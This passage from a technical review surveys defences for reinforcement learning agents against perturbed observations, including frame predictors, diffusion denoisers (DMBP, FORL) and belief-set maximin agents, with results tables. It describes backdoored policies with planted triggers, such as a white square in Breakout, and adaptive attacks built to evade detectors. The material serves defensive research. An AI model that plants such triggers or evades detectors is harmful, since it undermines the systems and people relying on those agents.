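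In these failures, the attacked frames must have spoiled the predictions, because the same predictor worked perfectly without an attack. The alarm threshold is not a likely cause, since Tekgul and colleagues set it at 0.01 and the agent therefore switched to the predicted frame even when the two frames led to only slightly different choices. To lose as badly as it did, the policy must have chosen badly on the predicted frames as well. The size of the perturbation does not explain the failures either, because the agent kept its full score under FGSM at every budget.

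One possible reason is that a fixed pattern resembles part of the background. A frame predictor learns to copy whatever stays in place, so it may copy the pattern into the predicted frame, where it fools the policy again. An FGSM pattern changes from frame to frame, so it is harder to copy. The experiment does not isolate the cause, but its result contradicts the general assumption that attacks on the policy do not harm the predictor.

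The protection of smoothed agents depended on the size of the perturbation, while that of visual foresight depended mainly on the type. In Pong, SA-DQN kept all 21 points under all five attacks at a budget of 0.01, but lost heavily under all of them at 0.02.

Tekgul and colleagues also propose an alarm that needs no frame predictor. It records how often each action follows another in normal play, and goes off when the current game departs too far from this pattern. In Pong, it detected all five attacks without a false alarm. But it does not replace the false frame, so the agent can only suspend the game or rely on another defence.

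Lin and colleagues leave adaptive attackers as an open problem but argue that using past frames makes the attacker's task harder. An attacker cannot change frames that the agent has already stored, so they must start the attack several steps early to fool the predictor, which gives the defender more chances to notice. This does little to hinder an attacker who alters every frame anyway, as the universal attacks do. Lin and colleagues also knew of no frame predictor that could be made to output an adversarial example for another network. The results with universal perturbations suggest that a predictor may do this even when the attacker does not aim for it.

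Later studies test attackers who target the whole defence. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) describes attacks optimised against the detector, the denoiser and the policy together. Other attackers make each false frame resemble the model's prediction. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *ARB4WM* that, for agents that plan with a learned latent world model, attacks on the learned dynamics can be as damaging as attacks on the policy.

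### Recovering a state from a backdoor trigger

The attacks so far exploit weaknesses that ordinary training leaves by accident. In a backdoor attack, the attacker creates the weakness by tampering with the training data or the rewards. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, define a backdoored policy by two conditions:

$$\pi^{bd}(\cdot\mid x)\approx\pi^{cl}(\cdot\mid x),\qquad \pi^{bd}(\cdot\mid f_\delta(x))\approx\pi^{tar}(\cdot\mid f_\delta(x))$$

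The backdoored policy acts like a clean one on an ordinary input x, but switches to behaviour the attacker chose when the function f adds the trigger δ to the input. Ordinary testing is therefore unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

Without a backdoor, an attacker has to compute a perturbation from the trained network and usually has to keep it small. A backdoor attacker instead chooses a trigger pattern before training ends and later only has to show it. The trigger does not need to be faint, because the policy has learned to respond to it. A common example in the Atari game Breakout is a 3-by-3-pixel white square in a corner of the screen. Adding the square to the agent's input is still an observation attack, since the true state of the game stays the same.

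In *Recover Triggered States*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023) use a dynamics model to remove the trigger without changing the backdoored policy. They tested the method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose observations are lists of numbers instead of images. The model, a small deterministic network with two hidden layers of 256 units, predicts the current state from the previous state and action. They trained it on 50,000 steps that the backdoored agent took in a clean environment, so the defender does not need to know the trigger.

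If the distance between the predicted and observed states exceeds a threshold, the agent acts on the predicted state, and the next prediction starts from that state too. This keeps the trigger out of the model's input but lets prediction errors build up. Visual foresight instead keeps feeding observed frames to its predictor.

Chen and colleagues try to limit this problem through the training loss, which has two terms:

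$$\big\|s_t-T(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big\|_2+\big\|a_t-\pi\big(T(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big)\big\|_2$$

The first term makes the model T predict the state accurately. The second makes the policy take nearly the same action on the predicted state as on the real one. Without the second term, a small error in the predicted state can cause a very different action, which moves the robot into a worse state and makes the next prediction harder.

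They tested two versions of an agent trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method for continuous actions. One had trained for 500,000 steps and the other for 800,000. The attacker showed the trigger for either one step or two consecutive steps in every twenty. The average returns were:

| Defence | 500,000 steps, one-step trigger | 500,000 steps, two-step trigger | 800,000 steps, one-step trigger | 800,000 steps, two-step trigger |
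|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,247 | 112 | 998 | 64 |
| Model trained on states only | 1,526 | 113 | 2,214 | 679 |
| Model trained on states and actions | 1,516 | 1,341 | 3,113 | 3,085 |

Without an attack, the agents scored 1,523 and 2,994. Both models protected the less-trained agent from the one-step trigger. The model trained on states alone gave almost no protection against two steps in a row, and adding the second loss term made it much more effective. Chen and colleagues report an average drop in return of only 1.41%, but this average includes cases where the protected agent scored slightly above normal and one where its return fell by 12%.

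The model with both terms predicted states less accurately than the model trained on states alone. For the less-trained agent, its average error in the state was 0.31, compared with 0.17, but the resulting error in the action was 0.08, compared with 0.35. A prediction that leads to the right action can therefore be a more useful replacement for an observation than one that is closer to the true state. Chen and colleagues also recommend comparing actions when the input is an image, as Lin and colleagues do.

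The evidence covers one simulated robot and triggers that last at most two steps. If a trigger stayed in view, the model would have to keep predicting from its own earlier predictions, and its errors could grow much larger.

A trigger can also look like a normal part of the environment. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, trained a Breakout agent with a missing tile in the wall as its trigger. An earlier defence, which keeps only the components of a frame that are common in clean play, removed the white square but not the missing tile. A dynamics model could do better, because tiles disappear only when the ball hits them. But a tile is small, and a model that predicts from observed frames would probably copy the gap into its next prediction. A model that predicts from its own predicted state would avoid this,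 as long as it detected the gap when the gap first appeared.

Recovering the state cannot help when the trigger is a real event. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) distinguishes triggers added to the observation from triggers formed by another agent's actions, such as a particular series of moves by an opponent. Because the opponent really makes those moves, an accurate model would reproduce them in the recovered state. PolicyGuard instead checks whether the agent's states and actions resemble its normal behaviour. Its average detection score was about 0.86 for both kinds of trigger, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

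A dynamics model can still help against such triggers if the defender uses it to plan. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches a simulator for opponent moves that make the agent fail. When similar moves appear during a game, the defence uses the simulator to find a safer action. In a contest between simulated humanoids, this raised the backdoored agent's win rate from 35% to 53%.

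## Denoising the state from its history with a diffusion model

Visual foresight and the backdoor defence for Hopper both discard a suspect observation and act on the model's prediction alone. This wastes information when the attacker can make only small changes, because the perturbed observation is still close to the true state. A Kalman filter uses both the prediction and the observation, but it needs equations of motion. For robots without known equations, learned denoisers similarly estimate the true state from the perturbed observation and its history.

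### Recurrent autoencoders

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) adds a detector and a denoiser to a trained policy without changing it. Both are variational autoencoders with a recurrent memory. The encoder turns the observations so far into the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution. The network draws a short code from this distribution, and the decoder turns the code back into an observation. Neither network receives the agent's actions, so they learn how observations usually follow one another under this policy, not how the environment would respond to other actions.

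The detector trains on normal runs to reproduce its input. It reproduces unfamiliar sequences badly, so it raises an alarm when any coordinate differs from its reproduction by more than a threshold. After an alarm, the agent acts on the denoiser's output. The denoiser trains on pairs of attacked and true observations, and its loss penalizes errors in reconstructing the true one.

Attacking a real robot to collect these pairs could make it fall, so Xiong and colleagues recorded normal runs and then computed perturbations for the stored observations. This works for MAD and for an attack that minimises the Q-value, since both need only the trained networks. It does not work for an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, or for one that plans a harmful series of actions and perturbs the observations to cause them. They therefore did not train the denoiser on those two attacks, but they tested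 it on all four.

The tests used five robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, each with a PPO policy and a policy trained with TD3, another method for continuous actions. On Hopper, the learned attacker reduced the TD3 policy's reward to 267, and the defence raised it to 2,814. The defence helped much less on Ant, where the defended PPO policy earned only 1,042 under the Q-value attack, compared with 5,538 without an attack. With no attacker, the defended policies kept 91% to 100% of their normal reward. Compared with ATLA, which trains the policy against a live attacker, the defence had a higher average reward under attack in six of ten cases and a higher worst-case reward in five.

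Xiong and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers, who optimised each perturbation against the policy and denoiser together while trying to avoid detection. The largest loss was 28% of the defended reward, on Ant. However, the reward rose in 23 of the 40 tests, once by 63%. Xiong and colleagues attribute the increases to the randomness of the autoencoders and the difficulty of fooling two networks at once. But an adaptive attacker can always use the static attack, so a competent one should never do worse than a static attacker. The attackers' search therefore often failed, and 28% probably underestimates the loss an adaptive attacker can cause.

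### How a diffusion model removes noise

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data to which its trainers have deliberately added noise. Let x⁰ be a clean list of numbers. The trainers add Gaussian noise in small steps, with variance β₁ at the first step, β₂ at the second and so on, and shrink the data slightly each time. After i steps the result is

$$x^i=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,x^0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\epsilon,\qquad \bar\alpha_i=(1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)\cdots(1-\beta_i)$$

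where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. As i grows, ᾱ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 and the noise drowns the data.

A neural network ε_θ receives the noisy list and the step number i, and predicts the noise. Its training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual noise. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean data:

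$$\hat x^0=\frac{x^i-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\;\epsilon_\theta(x^i,i)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}}$$

For example, if a sensor value is 1.00, ᾱ at the current step is 0.99 and the random draw is 0.80, the noisy value is 0.995 × 1.00 + 0.10 × 0.80, or 1.075. If the network predicts a draw of 0.70 instead of 0.80, the recovered sensor value is (1.075 − 0.10 × 0.70)/0.995, or about 1.01.

Nobody can tell from the number 1.075 alone how much of it is noise, so the network can estimate the noise only as well as it has learned which clean values are likely. Further information, called a condition, can narrow the range of likely values. For a robot, the recent states and the last action are useful conditions because they largely determine where the robot can be now.

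An image generator starts from pure noise and works backwards through all the steps. At each step, it removes some of the predicted noise and, except at the last step, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. The output is therefore a random sample from the distribution of images the network has learned, and another run gives a different image.

### Starting from the perturbed observation

Yang and Xu (2024), in *DMBP*, applied this method to policies trained offline, meaning from a fixed set of recorded data without any contact with the environment. Such a policy cannot train against a live attacker. DMBP, short for diffusion model-based predictor, learns from the same kind of recorded data and can be placed in front of any policy. At each time step it works as follows:

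1. It multiplies the perturbed observation by √ᾱ_k and treats the result as a clean state to which k steps of noise have been added.
2. The network predicts the noise from this value, the last action, the last four estimates of the state and the step number.
3. It removes part of the predicted noise and repeats the process until it reaches step 0.
4. It does all this 50 times in parallel and averages the results, because a single random sample may be a state that the robot would never reach.
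5. The policy acts on the average, which DMBP also stores for use in later estimates.

DMBP has no attack detector, so it denoises every observation, altered or not. It also uses the state's history, unlike Sun and Zheng's purifier for Atari frames.

DMBP has to add much less noise than an image generator does. If it added noise until nothing of the observation remained, it would have to reconstruct the state from history alone, like the frame predictor. Yang and Xu use only ten steps, which also reduces computation. With their published constants, the standard deviation of the added noise grows from 0.01 after the first step to about 0.16 after the tenth, slightly above the largest noise in their main tests.

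The number k specifies the noise level for the network. By the same schedule, sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 corresponds to about step 4, and 0.10 to about step 7. Setting k too low leaves noise in the estimate, and setting it too high can remove real information. The defender therefore needs some idea of the attacker's budget. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) states that DMBP's users have to set the number of steps by hand for each size and type of noise.

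The network has two parts. A U-net, a convolutional design common in image processing, extracts information from the recent estimates, and a smaller network then predicts the noise. Yang and Xu found that a single plain network given all the inputs performed poorly, partly because the most recent estimate matters more than the older ones and the plain network did not capture this.

### Errors that feed later errors

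DMBP's estimates depend on its earlier estimates, so an error in one can carry over to later ones. As with the linear plants, the error stays bounded if each step passes on only part of the previous error, but grows without limit if each step amplifies it.

Ordinary diffusion training does not prevent this amplification. The network trains on histories of true states from the recorded data, so it learns to rely fully on the history. At run time, the history is made up of the network's own estimates, which contain errors that were absent from training.

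Yang and Xu therefore train the network partly on its own output. They take a stretch of recorded data, add noise to M consecutive states and denoise them in order. In simplified form, the loss is

$$L=\big\|\epsilon_\theta(\tilde s_t,\,a_{t-1},\,\text{true history})-\epsilon_t\big\|^2+\sum_{m=t+1}^{t+M-1}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(\tilde s_m,\,a_{m-1},\,\text{estimated history})-\epsilon_m\big\|^2$$

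Here s̃ is a state with added noise and ε is the noise that the network should predict. The first term is the usual diffusion loss. In the sum, each denoised state replaces the oldest state in the history, so an error at one step makes later predictions harder and raises the loss. To save time, training computes each denoised state with the one-line formula for x̂⁰ instead of running the whole reverse process.

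Yang and Xu call the loss non-Markovian because it depends on a series of past estimates as well as the present state. Oh and colleagues trained their frame predictor on its own output for the same reason. DMBP sets M to 2 for HalfCheetah (a two-legged running robot), 4 for Walker2d (a two-legged walker) and 6 for Hopper.

To test the loss, they varied M on Hopper, using data from an expert policy. With M = 1, which leaves only the ordinary loss, errors built up severely, and increasingly so as training went on. Larger values made the policy much more robust, especially against strong noise, but raising M beyond 6 brought almost no further gain. In a plotted example, the estimate drifted away from the true state with the ordinary loss, while with M = 6 it strayed at some steps but returned.

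### Results on simulated robots

Yang and Xu tested five offline policies, with and without DMBP, under four kinds of perturbation: Gaussian noise, uniform noise within the budget, MAD, and an attack that minimises the Q-value. The table gives scores for one of the policies, Diffusion QL, on the D4RL benchmark, where 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. "Expert" and "mixed" describe the recorded data. The mixed data, which D4RL calls medium-replay, come from an agent that was still learning. Each pair gives the score without DMBP, then the score with it.

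| Robot and data | Noise scale | No attack | Gaussian | Uniform | MAD | Minimum Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 0.05 | 92.9 | 4.8 / 75.2 | 11.6 / 77.8 | 4.3 / 62.9 | 8.0 / 71.1 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 0.10 | 47.7 | 30.1 / 45.6 | 38.5 / 46.8 | 22.3 / 34.5 | 37.0 / 38.6 |
| Hopper, expert | 0.05 | 104.9 | 38.2 / 84.8 | 53.2 / 84.4 | 36.8 / 37.1 | 66.7 / 59.2 |
| Hopper, mixed | 0.10 | 95.7 | 25.9 / 85.9 | 33.9 / 94.9 | 9.9 / 38.3 | 51.2 / 62.5 |
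| Walker2d, expert | 0.10 | 109.6 | 93.3 / 109.1 | 107.2 / 109.4 | 36.6 / 88.2 | 101.1 / 102.4 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 0.15 | 93.1 | 19.2 / 91.3 | 64.2 / 91.1 | 7.2 / 66.1 | 47.2 / 68.0 |

Under random noise, DMBP restored most of the lost score, and almost all of it for policies trained on mixed data. One likely reason is that mixed data contain many more kinds of movement, including stumbles, which expert data rarely contain, so the model can still recover the state when the robot stumbles. When Gaussian noise on HalfCheetah rose from 0.05 to 0.10, the score of the policy trained on expert data with DMBP fell from 75.2 to 39.8.

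The results under attack vary more. On Hopper with expert data, DMBP gave Diffusion QL no protection against MAD and lowered its score under the minimum-Q attack. DMBP worked much better with CQL, which trains a policy using cautious value estimates. On mixed data, it brought CQL's score under MAD to within about eight points of normal on all three robots. DMBP can also help a policy already smoothed in training. On HalfCheetah with mixed data, RORL, an offline method that smooths both the policy and the value function, scored 22.5 under MAD without DMBP and 62.3 with it.

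These attacks were weak. For both MAD and minimum Q, the attacker drew 20 random perturbations at each step and chose the most harmful. Against DMBP, the attacker denoised all 20 before comparing them, so the attack took account of the defence. But 20 random guesses explore very little of a space with 11 or 17 dimensions, and an attack that follows gradients would find more harmful perturbations. Even so, on Hopper with mixed data, letting the attacker choose among 20 guesses reduced the defended score from 94.9 to 38.3 at the same budget. The main tests did not include PGD or a trained attacker such as PA-AD. Later work, including *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), uses diffusion models for the attack.

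The perturbations were also mostly independent from one step to the next. Independent errors tend to cancel out over a history, but an attacker can push in the same direction at every step. Yang and Xu's derivation of the loss assumes that the perturbed observation follows a Gaussian distribution, which need not hold under attack. DMBP's robustness is therefore empirical, with no certified bound on the estimation error or on how much an attacker can reduce the return.

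### Missing sensors, running cost and clean data

DMBP can also fill in missing sensor values, using the same technique that image editors use to fill holes in photographs. It starts the missing values from pure noise, so this task needs 100 diffusion steps instead of 10. At each step, it adds the amount of noise appropriate to that step to the working sensors' readings, denoises the missing values with the network, and combines the two sets. Because the two sets may not be consistent with each other, it then adds one step of noise to the combined values and denoises them again, repeating this several times.

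Yang and Xu hid between one and five of the 11 observed values on Hopper and of the 17 on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Policies trained on mixed data lost little of their normal score when DMBP filled the gaps. If an attacker controlled a few sensors, a defender could ignore them and use DMBP to reconstruct their values. But DMBP needs the positions of the missing values as input, so another method would first have to identify the compromised sensors. Yang and Xu also left the first observation of each episode complete, which gave the model a correct starting point.

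The repeated denoising takes time. With ten steps and 50 copies, DMBP evaluates its network 500 times for each action, although a graphics processor can handle the 50 copies together. In *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2025) used a fast graphics card, an RTX 4090, and measured about 87 milliseconds per training iteration with DMBP, compared with 25 for the same reinforcement learning method (soft actor-critic) without it. These times include network updates, so they are not the delay before each action, but they suggest that the extra time matters for a robot that has to react many times a second.

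Li and colleagues also found a setting where DMBP does not help. Their six tasks hide either the robot's velocities or its positions and add Gaussian noise to both observations and rewards. On every task, their own method, which also uses a diffusion model, earned at least 14% more than soft actor-critic alone and at least 29% more than DMBP. DMBP must therefore have earned less than soft actor-critic alone on the task with the 14% margin.

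DMBP also depends on clean training data. Liu, Yang and colleagues explain in *ADG* (2025) that it handles perturbations at run time but cannot cope with errors in the recorded data it learns from. Both inventors of DMBP co-wrote this later paper, which develops a diffusion method for repairing such data.

### Offsets that last a whole episode

A badly calibrated sensor may be wrong by the same amount all day. Ada and colleagues study this problem, in which every observation in episode j carries the same unknown offset b:

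$$o_t=s_t+b^{\,j}$$

A history of observations helps little here, because all of them are wrong by the same amount. If a robot crosses an open room while its position sensor reads two metres too far north, the readings are still consistent with the dynamics. If a filter combines its history with the latest reading, its estimate will gradually move to the false position, as the Kalman filter's did in the drift example. DMBP usually relies on a correct first state for protection, and Ada and colleagues report that it performs poorly without one.

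Their method, FORL, uses the one thing that a constant offset leaves unchanged, which is the difference between consecutive observations:

$$o_t-o_{t-1}=s_t-s_{t-1}$$

FORL's diffusion model receives only a recent series of these differences and the actions that caused them. It starts from noise and generates many candidates for the true state. For example, if a robot in a maze moves north for three steps and then hits a wall, it must now have a wall to the north and three steps of free space to the south. Several places in the maze may fit, and the candidates cluster around each one. The model is trained on ordinary recorded data with the standard noise-prediction loss, without examples of offsets.

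To choose among the clusters, FORL uses Lag-Llama, a general model for predicting time series, to forecast the offset from the offsets in earlier episodes. It subtracts the forecast offsets from the observation to get a second set of possible states. For each coordinate, FORL picks the value from this second set that is closest to any of the diffusion model's candidates. For example, if the forecasts put the robot at 2.0, 2.4 or 3.1 metres and the diffusion model's candidates are 2.5 and 7.0 metres, FORL picks 2.4. In the first few steps of an episode, before there is enough movement to analyse, FORL uses only the average forecast.

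Ada and colleagues tested FORL on two mazes with a rolling ball, three with a four-legged robot, and a kitchen task with a robot arm. The offsets came from five real-world time series. To make the comparison with DMBP fair, they first subtracted the average forecast offset and then used DMBP to correct the result. They also tried several settings for its diffusion steps and reported the best. All methods in the table use Diffusion QL as their policy, and each score is an average over the five series.

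| Task | No defence | Forecast only | Forecast and DMBP | FORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, medium maze | 10.0 | 37.2 | 34.6 | 74.1 |
| Ball, large maze | 3.5 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 38.8 |
| Four-legged robot, small maze | 16.1 | 44.9 | 51.4 | 75.1 |
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 18.9 | 42.1 | 40.1 | 48.7 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 6.0 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 34.6 |
| Kitchen | 13.8 | 18.1 | 16.7 | 21.3 |

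Adding DMBP to the forecast raised the score on two tasks and lowered it on four. On average over the six tasks, DMBP added less than one point, while FORL added about 22. RORL, which smooths the policy, was no substitute for FORL either. In the large ball maze, it scored 2.8 alone and 71.9 with FORL.

Without past offsets, which are not always available, FORL's diffusion model alone scored about as well as DMBP did with forecasts. Ada and colleagues also tested offsets that changed every 50 steps within an episode, and FORL again improved on the methods that lacked its diffusion model.

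None of these offsets came from an attacker. An attacker could choose each new offset independently of the earlier ones, which would make the forecast useless, and the diffusion model would then have to find the state from movement alone. That is possible where walls restrict movement but not in an open space, where the same movements fit every starting point. FORL also assumes that the offset is the only error. If an attacker changes the perturbation at every step, each difference between observations can be wrong by up to twice the budget, which may be more than the robot moves in one step. DMBP, by contrast, was built for errors that change at every step.

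## Tracking the set of possible true states

DMBP averages 50 samples and FORL picks one candidate, so both give the policy a single estimate of the true state. This is risky when the observations fit several states that need different actions. If a robot could be on either side of a pillar, the average position is inside the pillar. Sun and Zheng instead keep a belief set of every state the evidence allows and choose the action with the best worst-case outcome over that set.

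### The belief update

Let B(s̃) be the set of states within the budget ε of an observation s̃. The first belief set is M₀ = B(s̃₀), because the agent knows only that the true state is close to what it observed. Each later update has two parts. After taking action a, the agent pushes every state in the set through the dynamics. When the next observation arrives, it keeps only the results within the budget of that observation:

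$$M'_t=\{s' : P(s'\mid s,a_t)>0\ \text{for some}\ s\in M_t\},\qquad M_{t+1}=M'_t\cap B(\tilde s_{t+1})$$

Suppose a robot moves along a line and the budget is 1. An observation of 5 puts the robot somewhere in [4, 6]. It then moves by +1, which gives [5, 7]. If the next observation is 7, the robot must also be in [6, 8], which leaves [6, 7]. If the next observation is 9 instead, the robot would have to be in [8, 10], which does not overlap [5, 7], so either the model or the assumed budget is wrong.

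With several sensors, an empty set can also show which sensor is compromised. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) checks whether the states consistent with each sensor's reading overlap the predicted set. If they do not, that sensor is compromised and the estimator drops its reading, although smaller attacks can still go undetected. Sun and Zheng's agent, by contrast, has only one observation, and the attacker may alter all of it.

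If the dynamics model and the assumed attack budget ε are correct, the belief set always contains the true state. The first set contains it by definition. If the set at one step contains the true state, pushing that set through the model gives a set that contains the next true state. The attacker must report an observation within ε of that next state, so the observation cannot rule it out. Venkatesh and colleagues call a belief with this guarantee "sound".

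Observations narrow the set only when they disagree with the predicted motion. In the example, an observation of 6 after the move would have left all of [5, 7] possible. Observations therefore don't narrow the set if an attacker adds the same offset at every step, or if the sensor is accurate. Obstacles can also narrow the set. If there were a wall at 6, the move would leave the robot in [5, 6] even before a new observation.

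A Kalman filter would give each position a probability, but it requires the probability of each observation in each state. Here the attacker chooses the observation, so Sun and Zheng use a set without probabilities. The drawback is that a transition with a one-in-a-billion chance counts as much as a certain one. If Gaussian noise disturbed the robot's motion, every position would be possible after every move, and earlier observations would not rule any out. The exact update therefore suits environments where an action's outcome is certain or varies within fixed limits.

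### When the model has errors

Suppose the robot is at 6 when the observation is 5, and it moves 1.3 instead of the 1.0 that the model predicts. It is now at 7.3, outside the predicted range of [5, 7]. If the attacker reports 7.5, the agent keeps [6.5, 7]. This set is not empty, so nothing warns the agent that the true state is outside it.

A defender who knows that the model is never wrong by more than 0.3 can widen the predicted range by 0.3 at each end, to [4.7, 7.3]. Combining this range with the observation leaves [6.5, 7.3], which contains the true position. With a wider margin, earlier observations rule out fewer states. The margin has to cover the model's largest error, but for a neural network the defender usually knows only the errors on test data.

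*Data-Driven Set-Based Estimation using Matrix Zonotopes with Set Containment Guarantees* (Alanwar, Berndt and colleagues, 2021) tracks the set of possible states for linear systems. The method computes every linear model that fits the recorded data within a known noise bound, then applies all of them to the current set of possible states to get the next one. The true model is one of these, so the resulting set contains the true state. In simulations, the sets were about as large as a Kalman filter's three-standard-deviation region.

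Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Set-based State Estimation for Unknown Dynamical Systems from Noisy Output Data*, learn ranges for the sensor readings from recorded runs, without requiring the dynamics to be linear. They balance how narrow the ranges are against how many runs stay inside them. Their guarantee is probabilistic and applies only to new runs from the same distribution as the recorded ones. An attacker who misleads the controller changes that distribution, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

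### Choosing the action with the best worst case

The agent looks up the value of each action in every state of the belief set, notes the lowest, and takes the action whose lowest value is highest:

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\ \min_{m\in M_t}\ Q(m,a)$$

This is the maximin rule. Suppose the robot on the line can be at whole-numbered positions only, and there is a drop just beyond 7. Its action values are:

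| Action | At 5 | At 6 | At 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 8 | 10 | −50 |
| Wait | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The observation is 6 and the budget is 1, so the robot could be at 5, 6 or 7. An ordinary DQN uses the values for 6 and advances, although advancing has a value of −50 at 7. If all three positions are possible, the worst value is −50 for advancing and 3 for waiting, so the maximin rule makes the robot wait. If earlier observations have removed 7 from the belief set, the worst values are 8 and 3, and the robot advances instead of waiting unnecessarily.

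Sun and Zheng's algorithm for low-dimensional states, belief-enriched pessimistic DQN (BP-DQN), also uses the rule during training. It starts from a DQN trained without attacks and continues training against a PGD attacker. The ordinary DQN update values the next state by its best action, whereas BP-DQN uses the best worst-case value over the belief set:

$$y=R+\gamma\,\max_{a'}\ \min_{m\in M}\ Q(m,a')$$

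This caution can greatly lower the agent's score when nobody is attacking. On the five-by-five grid of Venkatesh and colleagues, the agent loses 1 point per step, gains 10 at a gold cell and loses 10 at a bomb. The attacker can report any neighbouring cell as the agent's position. Without an attacker, ordinary Q-learning scored about 7, but the maximin agent averaged −687, and 70% of its episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit.

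Venkatesh and colleagues evaluated 500 trained agents against 21 attackers and with no attacker. Of these agents, 268 did worst with no attacker, because honest observations rule out fewer possible states. The belief set held 3.6 cells on average without an attacker and 2.5 under attack. The researchers suspect that a budget of one cell is too large for such a small map. In a continuous version of the grid with a smaller budget, the agent lost less than half a point when there was no attack. They suggest using the maximin rule only when the belief set is large or the best two actions have similar values.

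### Approximating the set with particles

The exact update is easy to compute on a line or a small grid, but intersecting sets in a continuous space with many dimensions takes too much computation. BP-DQN therefore approximates the belief set with a neural network from *Particle Filter Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ma, Karkus and colleagues, 2019).

An ordinary particle filter represents uncertainty by a list of possible states, or particles, each with a weight. It moves the particles according to a known model and gives more weight to those that fit the latest observation. In the network, each particle is a list of learned features, and training supplies the functions that a designer would otherwise write by hand. At each step, the network does the following:

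1. A learned transition function moves each particle and adds random noise, whose size the network also learns.
2. A second learned function scores how well each particle fits the new input, and the network multiplies the particle's weight by this score.
3. The network draws a new list of particles, so that heavy ones tend to multiply and light ones to disappear.
4. An output function turns the weighted average of the particles into a prediction.

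The third step needs an adjustment because gradients cannot pass through ordinary resampling. With K particles, Ma and colleagues draw particle i with probability

$$q_i=0.5\,w_i+0.5/K$$

and give each copy a new weight proportional to w/q, which corrects for the altered probabilities. The training loss has two parts. One is the error of the prediction from the average particle, and the other rewards the whole collection of particles for making the true answer likely.

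Sun and Zheng trained the version based on long short-term memory, a common recurrent network, on 30 episodes in which both the agent and the attacker acted at random. It takes past observations and actions as input. They use 30 particles and apply the output function to each separately to get 30 predicted states. BP-DQN treats these states as the belief set and takes the minimum over them.

Unlike the exact set, these 30 states are not guaranteed to include the true state or one close to it. The network is trained to make predictions that are good on average, so it can leave out an unlikely state, which may be the one an attacker is exploiting. The network has also learned only how random attacks alter observations.

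Venkatesh and colleagues tried a similar particle network on CartPole, but their agent kept the pole up for only 132 steps without an attacker and 11 steps against a trained one. They replaced the particles with a box, a lower and an upper limit for each of the four sensor values, and computed the limits from the known equations of the cart and pole. Using the maximin rule over this box, an ordinary DQN with no training against attacks kept the pole up for the full 500 steps, both under random noise and against an attacker that chose the worst of 32 random guesses at each step.

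The particle method may have failed because of that one implementation. Unlike the particle network, the box needs the true equations. Even the box failed when the budget on the pole sensors doubled to 0.10. In a test with two trained agents, the worst of nine constant offsets reduced the average to 140 steps, compared with 11 for the ordinary DQN.

Sensors that the attacker can't falsify make the set of possible true states much smaller. When the attacker could falsify only the cart's position and the pole's angle, the two true velocity readings narrowed each range from 0.10 to about 0.009.

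### Results in a maze

Sun and Zheng tested BP-DQN in a continuous Gridworld, a ten-by-ten maze where the agent observes its own coordinates. At each step, the agent moves 0.5 units in one of eight directions. Gold adds 200 points to the score, a bomb subtracts 50 and each step subtracts 1. Episodes last at most 100 steps, so an agent that reaches neither gold nor a bomb scores −100. The table gives average scores over ten episodes, with standard deviations for the larger budget.

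| Agent | No attack | PGD, 0.1 | PGD, 0.5 | MinBest, 0.5 | PA-AD, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 156.5 | 128 | −53 ± 86 | 98.2 ± 137 | −35.9 ± 118 |
| SA-DQN | 20.8 | 46 | −100 ± 0 | −100 ± 0 | −67.8 ± 78.3 |
| WocaR-DQN | −63 | −100 | −63.2 ± 88 | −63.2 ± 88 | −63.2 ± 88 |
| BP-DQN | 163 | 165 | 176 ± 16 | 114 ± 114 | 177.2 ± 10.6 |

The gap between 176 for BP-DQN and −100 for SA-DQN under PGD exaggerates the benefit of tracking beliefs. SA-DQN scored only 20.8 without an attack, so it had never learned the maze well. The ordinary DQN is a better comparison because it did learn the maze. It fell to −53 under the same attack, so the advantage of BP-DQN is still large.

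Under MinBest, BP-DQN's standard deviation is as large as its average. Eight episodes that reached the gold and two that ran out of time would produce about these figures. The ordinary DQN scored 98.2 with an even larger spread, so ten episodes are too few to show that BP-DQN was better against this attack.

None of these tests used an attack designed to manipulate the belief, and Sun and Zheng leave such attacks as an open problem. The later attackers that could see the belief set did far more damage on the five-by-five grid.

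BP-DQN also benefits from clean training. When Sun and Zheng trained it in a maze already under PGD attack at a budget of 0.1, it scored about 102 against that attack, compared with 165 after clean training. They describe the losses from training under attack as small, but this one is about 38%.

They also tested parts of the method separately, under PGD at a budget of 0.5:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
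| Maximin alone | −71 ± 91 |
| Belief alone | 45.7 ± 134 |
| BP-DQN | 176 ± 16 |

"Maximin alone" uses the trained BP-DQN network but replaces the 30 predicted states with random samples from within the budget of the observation. The full method differs only in the source of its candidate states, so the rise from −71 to 176 measures what the history contributes.

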